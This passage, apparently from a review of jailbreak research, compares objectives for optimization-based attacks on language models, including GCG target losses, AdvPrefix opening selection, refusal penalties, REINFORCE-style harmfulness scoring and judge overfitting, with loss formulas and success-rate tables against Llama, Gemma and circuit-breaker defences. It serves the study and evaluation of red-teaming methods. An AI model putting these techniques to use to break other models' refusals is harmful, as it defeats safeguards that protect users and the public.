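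Sun and colleagues then looked at how the models begin their answers to harmless requests and changed the target to match. The starting loss fell to 1.26 for Llama-3 and 1.37 for Llama-2. If these figures are per-token averages, as they appear to be, some of the drop may occur because the later words of a stock phrase are easy to predict. The starting loss also doesn't measure what the model writes after the opening.

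Such differences may help explain why a method can work well on one model and badly on another. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that I-GCG, an improved version of GCG with a fixed target, succeeded on 89% of AdvBench requests with Vicuna and 15% with Llama-3. The paper presents this gap as a sign that an agreeing opening does not guarantee a harmful answer. The two rates alone cannot establish that, because the search may have failed to produce the opening on Llama-3.

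Llama-3 rarely starts an answer with "Sure" and often starts with "Here", so Zhu and colleagues changed the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is" and ran GCG again. The final losses were lower. The effect on success is less clear, because they report consistently higher rates in the main text but write in the figure caption that rates "remain the same or improve slightly". The test is good evidence that the standard opening is needlessly hard to reach on Llama-3. It also shows that an easier opening may do little to make the answers more harmful.

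#### Constraints the attacker does not need

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, identify two ways in which the standard target is too strict. It prescribes wording that the model might not use even when it complies (the response pattern constraint), and it penalises small deviations late in the target (the token tail constraint). If the target is "Here's a recipe for bread" followed by "Step 1:" on a new line, a model might instead offer a recipe for simple bread and print "Step 1" in bold. The attacker still gets what they wanted, but both differences raise the loss.

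To see how badly the target's wording fits the model, Yang and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss on the first ten tokens of its own answers to harmless requests, which was between 0.04 and 0.24. With GCG, the loss on the target remained well above this range even after the attack had succeeded.

They then removed the constraints one at a time. They removed the constraint on wording by stating the desired beginning in the prompt, so that the model's natural answer would match the target. They removed the constraint on later tokens by computing the loss on only the first few. They searched for one prompt using 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200, both on the model used in the search and on seven others.

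| Success rate (%) | Llama-3 | Transfer from Llama-3 | Llama-2 | Transfer from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both constraints in place | 31.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 | 20.5 |
| Only the later tokens freed | 25.8 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Only the wording freed | 51.0 | 44.8 | 81.7 | 49.3 |
| Both freed | 85.2 | 50.3 | 77.8 | 49.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement in transfer came from the target's wording. Ignoring the later tokens helped on Llama-3 once the wording fitted, but on its own it lowered every rate in the table. A few generic opening words may not tie the answer closely enough to the request, which is why Zou and colleagues objected to using "Sure" alone.

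The baseline for Llama-3 already used "Here is", so these gains come from more than swapping one standard phrase for another. However, they don't measure the effect of the loss alone, because an instruction on how to begin also changes the prompt and may help by itself. The Llama-3 baseline was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points over three runs, compared with 0.3 with both constraints removed.

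Ben-Tov and Sharif found a related effect on a newer model, Gemma-3-12B. Using a target taken from a jailbroken copy of the model raised the median success rate by a factor of more than 1.5.

### Why attackers still use an opening

Zhu and colleagues document these faults in the most detail, but their own objective still targets the opening of a response. Computing the probability of a fixed text takes one pass through the model and no sampling, whereas recognising a harmful answer often takes hundreds of tokens of output. Techniques that predict a model's future output from its internal state reach only a few tokens ahead.

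According to Beyer and colleagues' figures, one GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each. If the step compares 512 candidates, as in the original GCG, sampling a single answer for each would take more than five times as much computation as the step itself. One answer is also a poor estimate of how often a prompt leads to harm. Sampling answers only for a few promising candidates would take much less, so the computation needed is a stronger argument against the ideal objective than against looking at answers at all.

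The target loss also worked well on some of the models for which researchers first used it. In Liao and Sun's test on Vicuna-7B, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 93% of the requests, where an answer counted only if it passed both a refusal-phrase check and a classifier for harmful content. Vicuna was fairly likely to give the standard opening even before an attack, and once it agreed, it usually gave the harmful content. Gemma-2 agrees almost as readily under attack, but lowering the target loss further helps the attacker little, because so few of the failed attacks on it end in refusals.

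## What happens when the target continuation is changed

An attacker can keep the target loss but change the target opening. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard opening with one chosen for each model and request, then reran GCG and gradient AutoDAN. Success rates rose on all four models they tested, in one case from 5% to 78%. Other researchers have penalised refusals, lengthened the standard opening, or copied a model's usual way of starting an answer.

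### How AdvPrefix ranks openings

A useful opening must lead to a complete and faithful answer, and a search must be able to find a prompt that makes the model produce that opening. Zhu and colleagues measured both properties for each candidate.

The share of answers that are complete and faithful once the opening is in place can be called the follow-through rate. Its exact value depends on the finished attack prompt, which does not exist before the search, so Zhu and colleagues estimated it by prefilling. They had each model complete the opening 25 times after a simple hand-written prompt, and their judge counted the good answers. Across four models and 50 requests, higher estimated rates correlated with higher success in the finished attacks. The estimate is therefore useful, but a correlation pooled over many requests does not guarantee that it picks the best opening for any one of them.

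They measured the other property by the opening's starting loss, which is its target loss before the search changes anything. When the starting loss is high, the search has to reduce the loss by more.

The two measures conflict as openings get longer. Suppose a model has learned to refuse bread recipes. If the opening stops after "Here is", the model can still decline or write about modelling clay. If the opening also includes a title and the first quantity of flour, a real recipe will probably follow. But extending an opening never lowers its loss, and usually makes the starting loss much higher.

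Zhu and colleagues combined the two in a weighted sum, which amounts to

score = *w* × log(follow-through rate) − starting loss

Suppose the short bread opening has a starting loss of 4 and a recipe follows 10% of the time, while the long one has a starting loss of 15 and a recipe follows 80% of the time. With *w* = 1, the short opening scores higher, at −6.3 against −15.2. That score is roughly the log-probability of getting a recipe through each opening before any search. It is a poor basis for choosing, because the search will make the opening far more likely but doesn't directly target what comes after it. Zhu and colleagues set *w* to 20 in all their experiments. The long opening then scores higher, at −19.5 against −50.1. At this weight, halving how often a recipe follows lowers an opening's score as much as making the opening a million times less likely.

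They also tried several openings at once, with the loss

L(*x*) = −log [P(opening 1 | *x*) + … + P(opening *k* | *x*)]

If a prompt makes the model begin with "Here is a recipe" 30% of the time and with "Here is an easy recipe" 25% of the time, this loss is −log 0.55, or about 0.60. With only the first opening in the set, it would be about 1.20. Like the ideal objective, this loss adds up probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a prompt can achieve a low loss by making any of the openings likely. No opening in the set may be the beginning of another, since the same answer would then count twice.

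### The same search with a new target

The test used 50 highly harmful AdvBench requests and four open-weight models. GCG ran for 1,000 steps for each target and returned the prompt with the lowest loss. Zhu and colleagues scored the results with their own judge, which looks for complete and faithful answers. Each cell below shows the success rate with the standard opening, followed by the rate with a single selected opening.

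| Success rate (%) | GCG, 20-token suffix | GCG, whole prompt | Gradient AutoDAN, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0 → 24.0 | 42.1 → 72.6 | 26.3 → 39.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8 → 54.6 | 14.1 → 79.5 | 5.2 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 45.0 | 47.0 → 58.9 | 51.0 → 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2 → 42.0 | 7.4 → 51.2 | 19.7 → 36.0 |

The abstract of Zhu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper leads with the rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, which is among the largest in the table. The gains on Llama-3.1 are at the low end. When the search generated the whole prompt, the standard opening already worked on about half of the requests to Llama-3.1, and most of the failures were unfaithful answers. The new target barely changed the rate of unfaithful answers, which went from 39.0% to 39.4% with GCG and from 38.8% to 37.4% with gradient AutoDAN. Most of the improvement came from a drop in incomplete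 answers, from 11.0% to 0.7% with GCG and from 8.8% to 1.2% with gradient AutoDAN. With only 50 requests, a gain of nine points may also be partly due to chance.

Doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens had little effect with the standard opening on the three newer models, but with a selected opening it raised success by 8.5 to 15.1 points on all four models. This suggests that lowering the loss now produced more of the answers the attacker wanted. Using four openings instead of one made a clear difference only on Llama-3.1, where success with the 20-token suffix rose from 45.0% to 60.0%. On the other models, the two versions were within two points of each other.

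### More refusals and more harmful answers

On Gemma-2, the selected openings raised both the refusal rate and the success rate. These are the outcomes for GCG with a 20-token suffix.

| Outcome on Gemma-2 (%) | Standard opening | Selected opening |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Incomplete answer | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Unfaithful answer | 67.8 | 35.0 |
| Complete and faithful answer | 11.2 | 42.0 |

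If every answer other than a refusal counted as a success, the standard opening would score 96% and the selected opening 83%. A developer who relied on this measure would conclude that the selected opening weakened the attack, even though it nearly quadrupled the share of complete and faithful answers.

The success rate is the share of answers that are not refusals multiplied by the share of those that are complete and faithful. It is 0.96 × 0.117, or 11.2%, for the standard opening and 0.83 × 0.506, or 42.0%, for the selected opening. The selected opening slightly lowered the first share but more than quadrupled the second, and a measure based only on refusals would capture only the decrease.

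Refusals probably rose because the selected openings are harder to reach. Gemma-2 readily produces the standard opening under attack, and Zhu and colleagues treat a direct refusal as a sign that the search did not lower the loss far enough. The results with a longer suffix fit this explanation. With a 40-token suffix, refusals under the selected opening fell from 17.0% to 10.4%, and success rose to 51.0%.

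Gradient AutoDAN shows the same pattern on Llama-2. Refusals rose from 16.1% to 25.4%, unfaithful answers fell from 57.2% to 35.0%, and success rose from 26.3% to 39.7%. In the earlier table, success rose in all twelve comparisons. Refusals also rose in five of them, though three of those increases were under three percentage points. Choosing targets by refusal rate alone would have meant picking the worse target in all five cases.

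### How harmful the answers were

A success rate gives every complete and faithful answer the same score, so Zhu and colleagues also used their pairwise judge to compare the attacked model's answers with those of an uncensored copy of Llama-3.1, which had been retrained to stop refusing. GCG won about 10% of these comparisons with the standard opening and between 30% and 50% with the new openings. A rate of 50% would mean that the attacked model was as harmful as the uncensored one.

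Part of that increase reflects the higher success rates. A refusal will hardly ever win such a comparison, so an attack that succeeds more often also wins more often, even if its successful answers are no more harmful than before. Win rates and success rates rose by broadly similar factors, so the comparison gives little reason to think that individual successes became more harmful.

The uncensored model also has only 8 billion parameters, so matching it is a modest achievement. Zhu and colleagues note that no model in their tests gave materially harmful information beyond what is available on the internet. Even a complete and faithful answer might therefore have told an attacker nothing they couldn't find with a search engine.

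### Whether the judge favoured its own choices

Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select the openings and to score the attacks, which risks circularity. If the judge tends to misclassify long, well-formatted but useless answers as harmful, it would select openings that lead to such answers and then count them as successes. The success rate would rise even if the answers were no more useful to an attacker.

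To check for this, Zhu and colleagues rescored the runs in which GCG wrote the whole prompt, using three other judges that had no part in selecting the openings. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose, according to each judge, after the change of target.

| Rise in success rate (points) | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Zhu and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
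| Llama-2-7B | 27.9 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4 | 44.2 | 69.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.6 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.8 | 50.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 |

All three judges' scores showed an improvement on every model. If the selection had rewarded the selecting judge's own scoring errors, the gains should be largest under that judge. That happens only on Llama-2, by less than a point, and on Gemma-2 its gains are the smallest. For these runs, this is good evidence against that explanation.

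The check does not cover the suffix attacks or gradient AutoDAN, and different judges can make the same mistakes. The 800 answers that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand all came from attacks with the standard opening, so it is unknown how well their judge agrees with human labels on answers that the new openings produce.

#### A less favourable comparison

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, a later paper by other researchers, reports much less benefit from AdvPrefix. It compares several methods on 100 AdvBench requests, with 300 search steps each. Averaged over four models, AdvPrefix succeeded on 29.0% of requests and plain GCG on 27.5%. (The paper gives the GCG average as 25.5%, which does not match its per-model figures.) AdvPrefix did better than GCG on Mistral (37% against 22%), Vicuna (33% against 27%) and Qwen2.5 (21% against 19%). It did worse on Llama-3 (25% against 42%), the only model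 both studies tested.

The shorter search may explain some of this. An opening with a high starting loss needs more steps, and 300 is less than a third of what Zhu and colleagues allowed. But the two studies must also differ in other ways, because plain GCG scored 42% on Llama-3 in the later test, more than three times its rate in Zhu and colleagues' suffix experiment, despite the shorter search. The later test used a different scorer, which may have counted more of GCG's answers as successes. Its results still show that the advantage of selected openings can disappear when the search budget and scoring rule change. AdvPrefix was also slower on Llama-3, taking 23.2 hours for the whole test set compared with 16.1 for GCG.

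### Penalising refusals

The objective that Zhou and colleagues call DSN, for "Don't Say No", keeps the affirmative target and adds a penalty for refusing:

L = L(affirmative) + α × L(refusal)

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts. The rationale for penalizing refusals is that they use a few stock phrases, so they are easier to describe in a loss than harmful answers, which vary widely. The penalty covers a list of these phrases at every position in the part of the answer being considered, so it can also discourage a model from agreeing first and refusing a sentence later.

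For an unwanted token with probability *p*, the penalty is −log(1 − *p*). This is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1, and it approaches zero as *p* does. The more obvious penalty, log *p*, reverses the sign of the usual loss. It falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the search could keep improving its score by making an improbable refusal even less probable while neglecting the affirmative target.

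Zhou and colleagues also tried to counter token shift by giving more weight to the early tokens of the affirmative target. The weights fall from nearly 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. In the published formula, each weight multiplies a token's probability. Taking the logarithm turns the weights into an added constant that is the same for every prompt, so they cannot affect which prompt scores best. The weights would have to multiply each token's term in the loss to have the intended effect, and the program presumably does this.

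DSN clearly outperformed GCG against Llama-2 on AdvBench, as measured by both phrase matching and the HarmBench classifier. Both attacks succeeded nearly every time against Vicuna and Mistral. The HarmBench result matters more, since a search that penalises refusal phrases will naturally do well when success is measured by their absence. Phrase matching agreed with human labels 74% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

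Zhou and colleagues also put the DSN loss into gradient AutoDAN and tested it on Vicuna and Mistral. They left out Llama because both versions, with and without the DSN loss, seemed to fail on it. However, Zhu and colleagues got gradient AutoDAN to work on 26.3% of requests with Llama-2, even with the standard opening. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues looked for one suffix that works on many requests, while Zhu and colleagues wrote a full prompt for each request.

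Wu and colleagues later compared DSN with GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests. By the HarmBench classifier, DSN raised the success rate from 30.0% to 40.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.4% to 64.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.8% to 6.2% on Gemma-3-12B. On Llama-2-13B, DSN's average StrongREJECT score was lower than GCG's (0.174 against 0.216). The results may differ because models fail to help in different ways. Penalizing refusals can do little when a model rarely refuses and mostly gives unfaithful answers, as Gemma-2 did under GCG.

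### Adding to the standard opening

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, changed the affirmative target by hand, adding a short statement in which the model describes its own output as harmful. In their method, I-GCG, this statement comes between the agreement and the repeated request. They argue that a plain agreement gives too little direction, so the model can produce the opening and then refuse.

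I-GCG also changes the search. It can replace several tokens in one step and starts from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request. Jia and colleagues tested each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 AdvBench requests. They counted an answer as a success only if it passed a refusal-phrase check, a check by GPT-3.5 and a manual review.

| Change to GCG | Success rate (%) | Average steps |
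|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 510 |
| Altered target only | 82 | 955 |
| Several tokens per step only | 72 | 418 |
| Better starting suffix only | 68 | 64 |
| All three | 100 | 55 |

The altered target raised success the most but nearly doubled the number of steps. AdvPrefix's two criteria describe the same trade-off. A longer, stranger opening is harder to get the model to produce, but it seems to make a useful answer more likely afterwards. The two changes to the search more than offset the extra steps.

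Jia and colleagues also tried five other wordings of the inserted statement, and each reached 100%. They take this as evidence that harmful guidance in general helps. But the full method had already reached 100%, so the test could not show a difference between wordings. The test also left out the full method with the standard target.

*Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar harmful template, but reports that the loss kept falling during the search while the answers did not consistently become more harmful, which is the problem such targets are supposed to solve. The template still covers only the opening of the answer. The method therefore splits the search into two stages, the first of which looks for a suffix that works together with the harmful answer it produces.

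### Matching a model's habits

A target can also imitate how a model normally starts its answers. Sun and colleagues did this for ADV-LLM, a language model they trained to write jailbreak suffixes. Taking the targets from each model's usual answers to harmless requests lowered the starting loss, and adding a plain instruction about how to begin lowered it further, to about 0.8 on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.

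In AdvPrefix's terms, this improves the starting loss but does not control the follow-through rate. A phrase that a model uses before many kinds of harmless help may be easy to produce, but it does little to make a harmful answer follow. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM succeeded on 54% of requests with Llama-2 and 68% with Llama-3. The target alone does not explain these figures, which also reflect the hand-written start of each suffix and five rounds of training on suffixes that had worked.

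*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* takes the matching further by changing the target during the search, because the model's likely answers change with the prompt. The method repeatedly samples answers to the current prompt, picks a harmful and relevant one, and uses its first 20 tokens as the next target. Since the model has just produced that text itself, the search does not have to force an unnatural opening. This method averaged 98.8% in the same comparison where AdvPrefix averaged 29.0%. In a separate test with no limit on the number of rounds, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* reports 100% on each of 40 open-weight models.

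The number of rounds is a better guide to the models' robustness than the 100% figure, because the search could continue on each request until its scorer accepted an answer. The average ranged from 1.6 rounds for Llama-3.1-8B to 65 for GPT-OSS-20B.

The scoring is circular in the same way as AdvPrefix's, since the method picks targets and measures success on the same five qualities. The final score weights harmfulness at 0.4 and relevance, usefulness, absence of refusal and coherence at 0.15 each, and an answer passes at 0.6. A completely harmless answer with full marks on the other four qualities would score 0.6 and pass. If someone asked how to pick a lock and the model clearly explained how to find a licensed locksmith, a lenient scorer could come close to counting that as a jailbreak.

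## Objectives that score the whole answer

A well-chosen opening makes a harmful answer more likely, but the target loss doesn't measure whether the model gives one. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed text with a score for the model's answers. They searched for the prompt that maximises the average harmfulness, as rated by a judge, of the answers the model would give.

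### Expected harmfulness

Let *h*(*y*) be the judge's score for an answer *y*, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The objective for a prompt *x* is

expected harmfulness(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *h*(*y*), summed over every possible answer *y*

Suppose a model has learned to refuse bread recipes. Given a certain prompt, it refuses half the time, gives a vague outline 30% of the time and gives a full recipe 20% of the time. If the judge scores these answers 0, 0.4 and 1, the expected harmfulness is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.32. A full recipe gets the same score whether it begins "First, warm the milk" or "Sure, here is".

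This is close to Zhu and colleagues' ideal loss. If the judge gives 1 to every complete and faithful answer and 0 to everything else, the expected harmfulness equals the sum inside that loss. If the judge also gives scores in between, the expected harmfulness equals the probability of a harmful answer as long as the judge is calibrated, so that, for example, 40% of the answers it scores at 0.4 are harmful.

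Geisler and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The target loss is not consistent. In one of their examples, GCG found a prompt that gave the affirmative target a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then continued harmlessly. Expected harmfulness is consistent in principle, but only as far as the judge's scores are right.

### Weighting the sampled answers

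There are far too many possible answers to add up, so the search has to estimate the expected harmfulness from a few samples. A score for a finished answer does not show which token of the prompt to change, however. Geisler and colleagues solve this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. The program scores the sampled answers and then looks for a prompt that makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. For *K* sampled answers, the loss is

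L(*x*) = −[*w*₁ × log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + … + *w*ₖ × log P(*y*ₖ | *x*)]

where the weight *w* of each answer is its own score minus the average score of the other answers.

If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45. The search therefore tries to make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The weights are relative, so the answer that scored 0.2 would have had a positive weight if the other two had scored 0. When all the answers score the same, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. A small constant in the full formula prevents this by making the search avoid all the answers when all are harmless and favour them when all are harmful.

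The affirmative target is a special case. If the program never samples the model and always uses one prewritten text, "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", with a score of 1, there are no other scores to subtract. The weight is then 1 and the loss becomes −log P(target | *x*), which is the target loss. GCG therefore uses one prewritten text in place of all the answers the model might give, and assumes that text's score without checking it.

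The method that Geisler and colleagues actually ran lies between the two. A model that refuses nearly everything will rarely produce a harmful answer by chance, so early samples would be almost useless. The program therefore works with up to four answers:

- the affirmative target, which always gets a score of at least 0.5
- a random answer to the current prompt
- the greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step
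- a harmful answer from earlier in the search, if there has been one

This choice biases the estimate, which Geisler and colleagues accept in return for a faster search. The model's own answers mattered a great deal. On Llama 3 8B, the affirmative target alone gave a success rate of 35%, and adding a random answer hardly changed that. Including the earlier harmful answer raised the rate to 56%, and then adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. Other work from 2025 and 2026, such as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, keeps the target loss but takes the targets from the model's own answers.

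In one run that Geisler and colleagues plot, a randomly sampled answer was harmful at step 7 and the greedy answer was harmful at step 17. After that, the prewritten affirmative target became less likely again while the sampled answers became more harmful. The target had helped start the search, which then moved towards answers that the model was more likely to give.

#### What it costs

To save computation, Geisler and colleagues sample answers only for the current prompt, once per step, and then calculate how likely those answers are under each candidate prompt. Even so, a step took on average 9.4 times as long as a step of ordinary GCG, mostly because the answers are much longer than the opening that GCG targets. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better than ordinary GCG at most time budgets, even though GCG could run for 5,000 steps, ten times its usual number.

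### Results on HarmBench

Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on 200 HarmBench requests with two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD treats the choice of each token as continuous during the search, then rounds to real tokens. HarmBench's classifier graded the greedily decoded answer to each final prompt.

| Success rate (%) | GCG, affirmative target | GCG, expected harmfulness | PGD, affirmative target | PGD, expected harmfulness |
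|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The rate rose in all ten comparisons, by between 5 and 38 percentage points. The smallest gain, for PGD on Llama 2, could be due to chance, with 200 requests and one run each. The table counts only the greedy answer, so it doesn't show how often a prompt would get a harmful answer if the model's answers varied, as they do in most chat products.

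Some of the successful answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. An affirmative target would have steered the search away from such answers.

GCG uses its objective twice in each step, first to propose changes to the prompt and then to choose among them. Geisler and colleagues separated the two uses on Llama 3. The attack still worked well when they used the affirmative target to propose changes and the new objective to choose among them. Even with random proposals, choosing with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing better among prompts, a task for which Liao and Sun had found the target loss unreliable.

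#### A better opening or a better objective

Geisler and colleagues also combined their method with openings from AdvPrefix. They ran every combination on Llama 3 8B and on a version of it with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content.

| Success rate (%) | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss, standard opening | 35 | 2 |
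| Target loss, AdvPrefix opening | 70 | 14 |
| Expected harmfulness, standard opening | 73 | 23 |
| Expected harmfulness, AdvPrefix opening | 81 | 48 |

On the undefended model, changing the opening helped almost as much as changing the objective. With a well-chosen opening, scoring whole answers added only 11 points. The objective mattered more on the defended model, where the AdvPrefix opening reached 14% with the target loss and 48% with expected harmfulness. The openings came from the undefended model, so they may have suited the defended one less well. Unlike a search with a fixed target, a search that adapts to the answers it gets can compensate for that.

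The paper's abstract reports that the attack success rate against circuit breakers rose from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. For these requests, the search also started from the successful answer instead of the standard opening. If they were the 73% of requests in the table, 50% of them is about 37% of all requests, assuming the others would have failed. Changing only the objective raised the rate from 2% to 23%.

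### The same search with a different score

When Geisler and colleagues changed the objective, they also used new answers, longer texts and a different rule for picking the final prompt. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the score more cleanly in *ECHO*. They ran the same 100 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and changed only the score used to rank the candidate prompts.

| Score that guided the search | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success (%) | Seconds per request |
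|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 1 | 74.0 |
| Share of the request's words that appear in the answer | 0.099 | 2 | 74.5 |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 0.253 | 8 | 81.9 |
| Harmfulness of the answer | 0.793 | 59 | 81.8 |

The searches guided by the opening and by harmfulness ran for the same time, so neither benefited from a longer run. The search guided by the opening even had more access to the model, because its score uses the model's output probabilities, while the harmfulness score uses only the text of the answer.

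The harmfulness score comes from HarmSig, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 29,744 answers to reproduce the average rating of three larger models. On answers outside the training set, its ranking correlated with theirs at 0.85. HarmSig is small enough to score every answer during a search. It receives the answer without the request, so it cannot detect when a harmful answer is off topic.

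Before the comparison, Wu and colleagues tuned the search's settings to produce high HarmSig scores, which may have put the other scores at a disadvantage. Another of their tests suggests that the tuning explains only a small part of the gap. A simpler search without the tuned settings still succeeded on 48% of the requests when guided by HarmSig, six times its rate when guided by the opening. The result comes from one 2023 model and a repetitive set of requests, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models.

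#### AutoDAN in the wider comparison

Wu and colleagues also compared complete attacks on all 520 AdvBench requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, genetic AutoDAN had a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.045 and a HarmBench success rate of 0.58% (three requests). GCG reached 0.303 and 30.0%. ECHO reached 0.710 and 66.0% with one prompt per request, and its success rate rose to 80.4% when only one of 25 prompts had to succeed.

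They attribute the low scores of GCG and AutoDAN to the affirmative target, because Llama-3.1 often agrees and then gives an evasive answer. This can't fully explain AutoDAN's low score, since with the same kind of target it succeeded on 51.7% of the requests with Qwen2.5-7B and 16.4% with Gemma-3-12B, well above GCG's 0.8% on Gemma. AutoDAN starts from a well-known hand-written prompt, and Llama-3.1's developers may have trained it to refuse similar prompts. If so, most of AutoDAN's failures would be plain refusals, which a better objective might not have prevented.

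#### What human readers found

Two annotators read 200 of ECHO's answers, half from Qwen2.5-7B and half from Llama-2-13B, without seeing any automatic scores. They counted 70.5% and 72.5% of the answers as successes, and the HarmBench classifier counted 71.0%. The classifier agreed with them on 94.5% and 91.5% of the individual answers, about as often as they agreed with each other (95.0%).

This is good evidence that ECHO's high success rates on those two models are real. It is less direct evidence about the change of score, because the annotators read no answers from Llama-2-7B or from the search guided by the opening.

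### Whether the search learns to please its judge

Every judge makes mistakes, and a search that maximises a judge's score can exploit them. Suppose a judge of bread recipes gives high scores to anything with numbered steps. The search may find a prompt that makes the model write ten numbered steps with no useful content, because that is easier than getting a recipe. If the same judge then grades the attack, it counts these answers as successes, a risk that also applied to AdvPrefix.

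The studies differ in how well they guard against this. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) includes a human check. Its attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), also maximises expected harmfulness, but it trains a language model to write the prompts instead of searching for each one.

| Attack | Judge that guided the search | Judge that graded the results | Human check |
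|---|---|---|---|
| GCG version by Geisler and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | The same | No systematic check |
| PGD version by Geisler and colleagues | A smaller HarmBench classifier | HarmBench's main classifier | No systematic check |
| ECHO, by Wu and colleagues | HarmSig | StrongREJECT and HarmBench classifier | Two annotators, 200 answers |
| *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* | GPT-4o, on five qualities | The same | Spot checks, without figures |
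| IHO | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, with the HarmBench classifier as a check | One author, blind to attack and defence |

The success rates of 73% on Llama 3 and 23% against circuit breakers both come from the GCG version, which used the same judge to guide the attack and to measure its success. The 100% success rate of *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* has the same weakness.

#### Two judges on the same answers

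For the PGD version, Geisler and colleagues report both judges' verdicts on the first 128 tokens of the answers, which allows a direct test. With the affirmative target, where no judge guided the search, attack success rates were on average 3 points higher under the smaller judge than under the main judge. When the smaller judge guided the search, the gap was almost 13 points. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the smaller judge counted 96% of these attacks as successes and the main judge counted 70%.

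The gap widens when a judge guides the search, as it would if the search overfit to that judge. But most of the improvement remained when a different judge scored the answers. On these short answers, the main judge still gave the new objective higher rates than the affirmative target on four of the five models. The exception was Llama 3, at 48% for the new objective against 55% for the affirmative target. When answers could run to 512 tokens, the new objective had higher rates on all five models. However, both judges come from HarmBench and may make some of the same mistakes.

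The published figures are not enough to run the same test on the GCG results. Some of the rise from 35% to 73% may be inflation of this kind. PGD's smaller gain on Llama 3, from 57% to 69%, is consistent with that, but the two search methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether inflation is the cause.

#### Human labels for Geisler and colleagues' attack

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled answers to several attacks, including the GCG version. The judge JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.48 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to this version, compared with 0.64 on answers to ordinary GCG. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The answers from the judge-guided search were thus harder to judge, even for a judge that Geisler and colleagues had not used in the search.

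The study also found that human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. This is limited evidence against the objective because people read only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. If a search turns refusals into harmful answers, the refusals never enter the sample and the average rating stays flat. The finding therefore shows that the flagged answers did not clearly become more harmful, but it doesn't show whether there were more of them. Beyer and colleagues saw much the same pattern in StrongREJECT's scores.

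#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The human check of IHO addresses the question most directly, because StrongREJECT both trained the attacking model and graded its results. One author labelled a random selection of answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8. The share that was really harmful, *p*, then gives a corrected success rate. A request for which the judge flagged *K* answers counts as

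1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

of a success, which is the probability that at least one of the flagged answers is harmful. With *p* = 0.3 and five flagged answers, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

The judge overstated success by up to 213%, so a reported rate could be more than three times the corrected one. After correction, IHO still clearly outperformed the untrained version of the same attack. This also held on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a content filter, where StrongREJECT had put the success rates at 85.0% for IHO and 27.5% for the untrained version. Training against an imperfect judge had made the answers more harmful as well as higher-scoring.

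The corrected rates may still be too high. The formula treats the judge's mistakes as independent, but a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request will probably misclassify similar answers to the same request. In that case, all five flagged answers in the example could easily be harmless.

A separate grader does not remove the problem either. In one ECHO experiment, Wu and colleagues sent prompts found on Llama-2-7B to GPT-5.4 without further search. By the HarmBench classifier, none of the 100 requests succeeded with one prompt each, and 10% succeeded with at least one of 25 prompts. Yet the mean StrongREJECT score with 25 prompts was 0.564, which would normally suggest that harmful answers were common. Both graders were independent of HarmSig, but their scores still conflicted. No human readers checked these answers.

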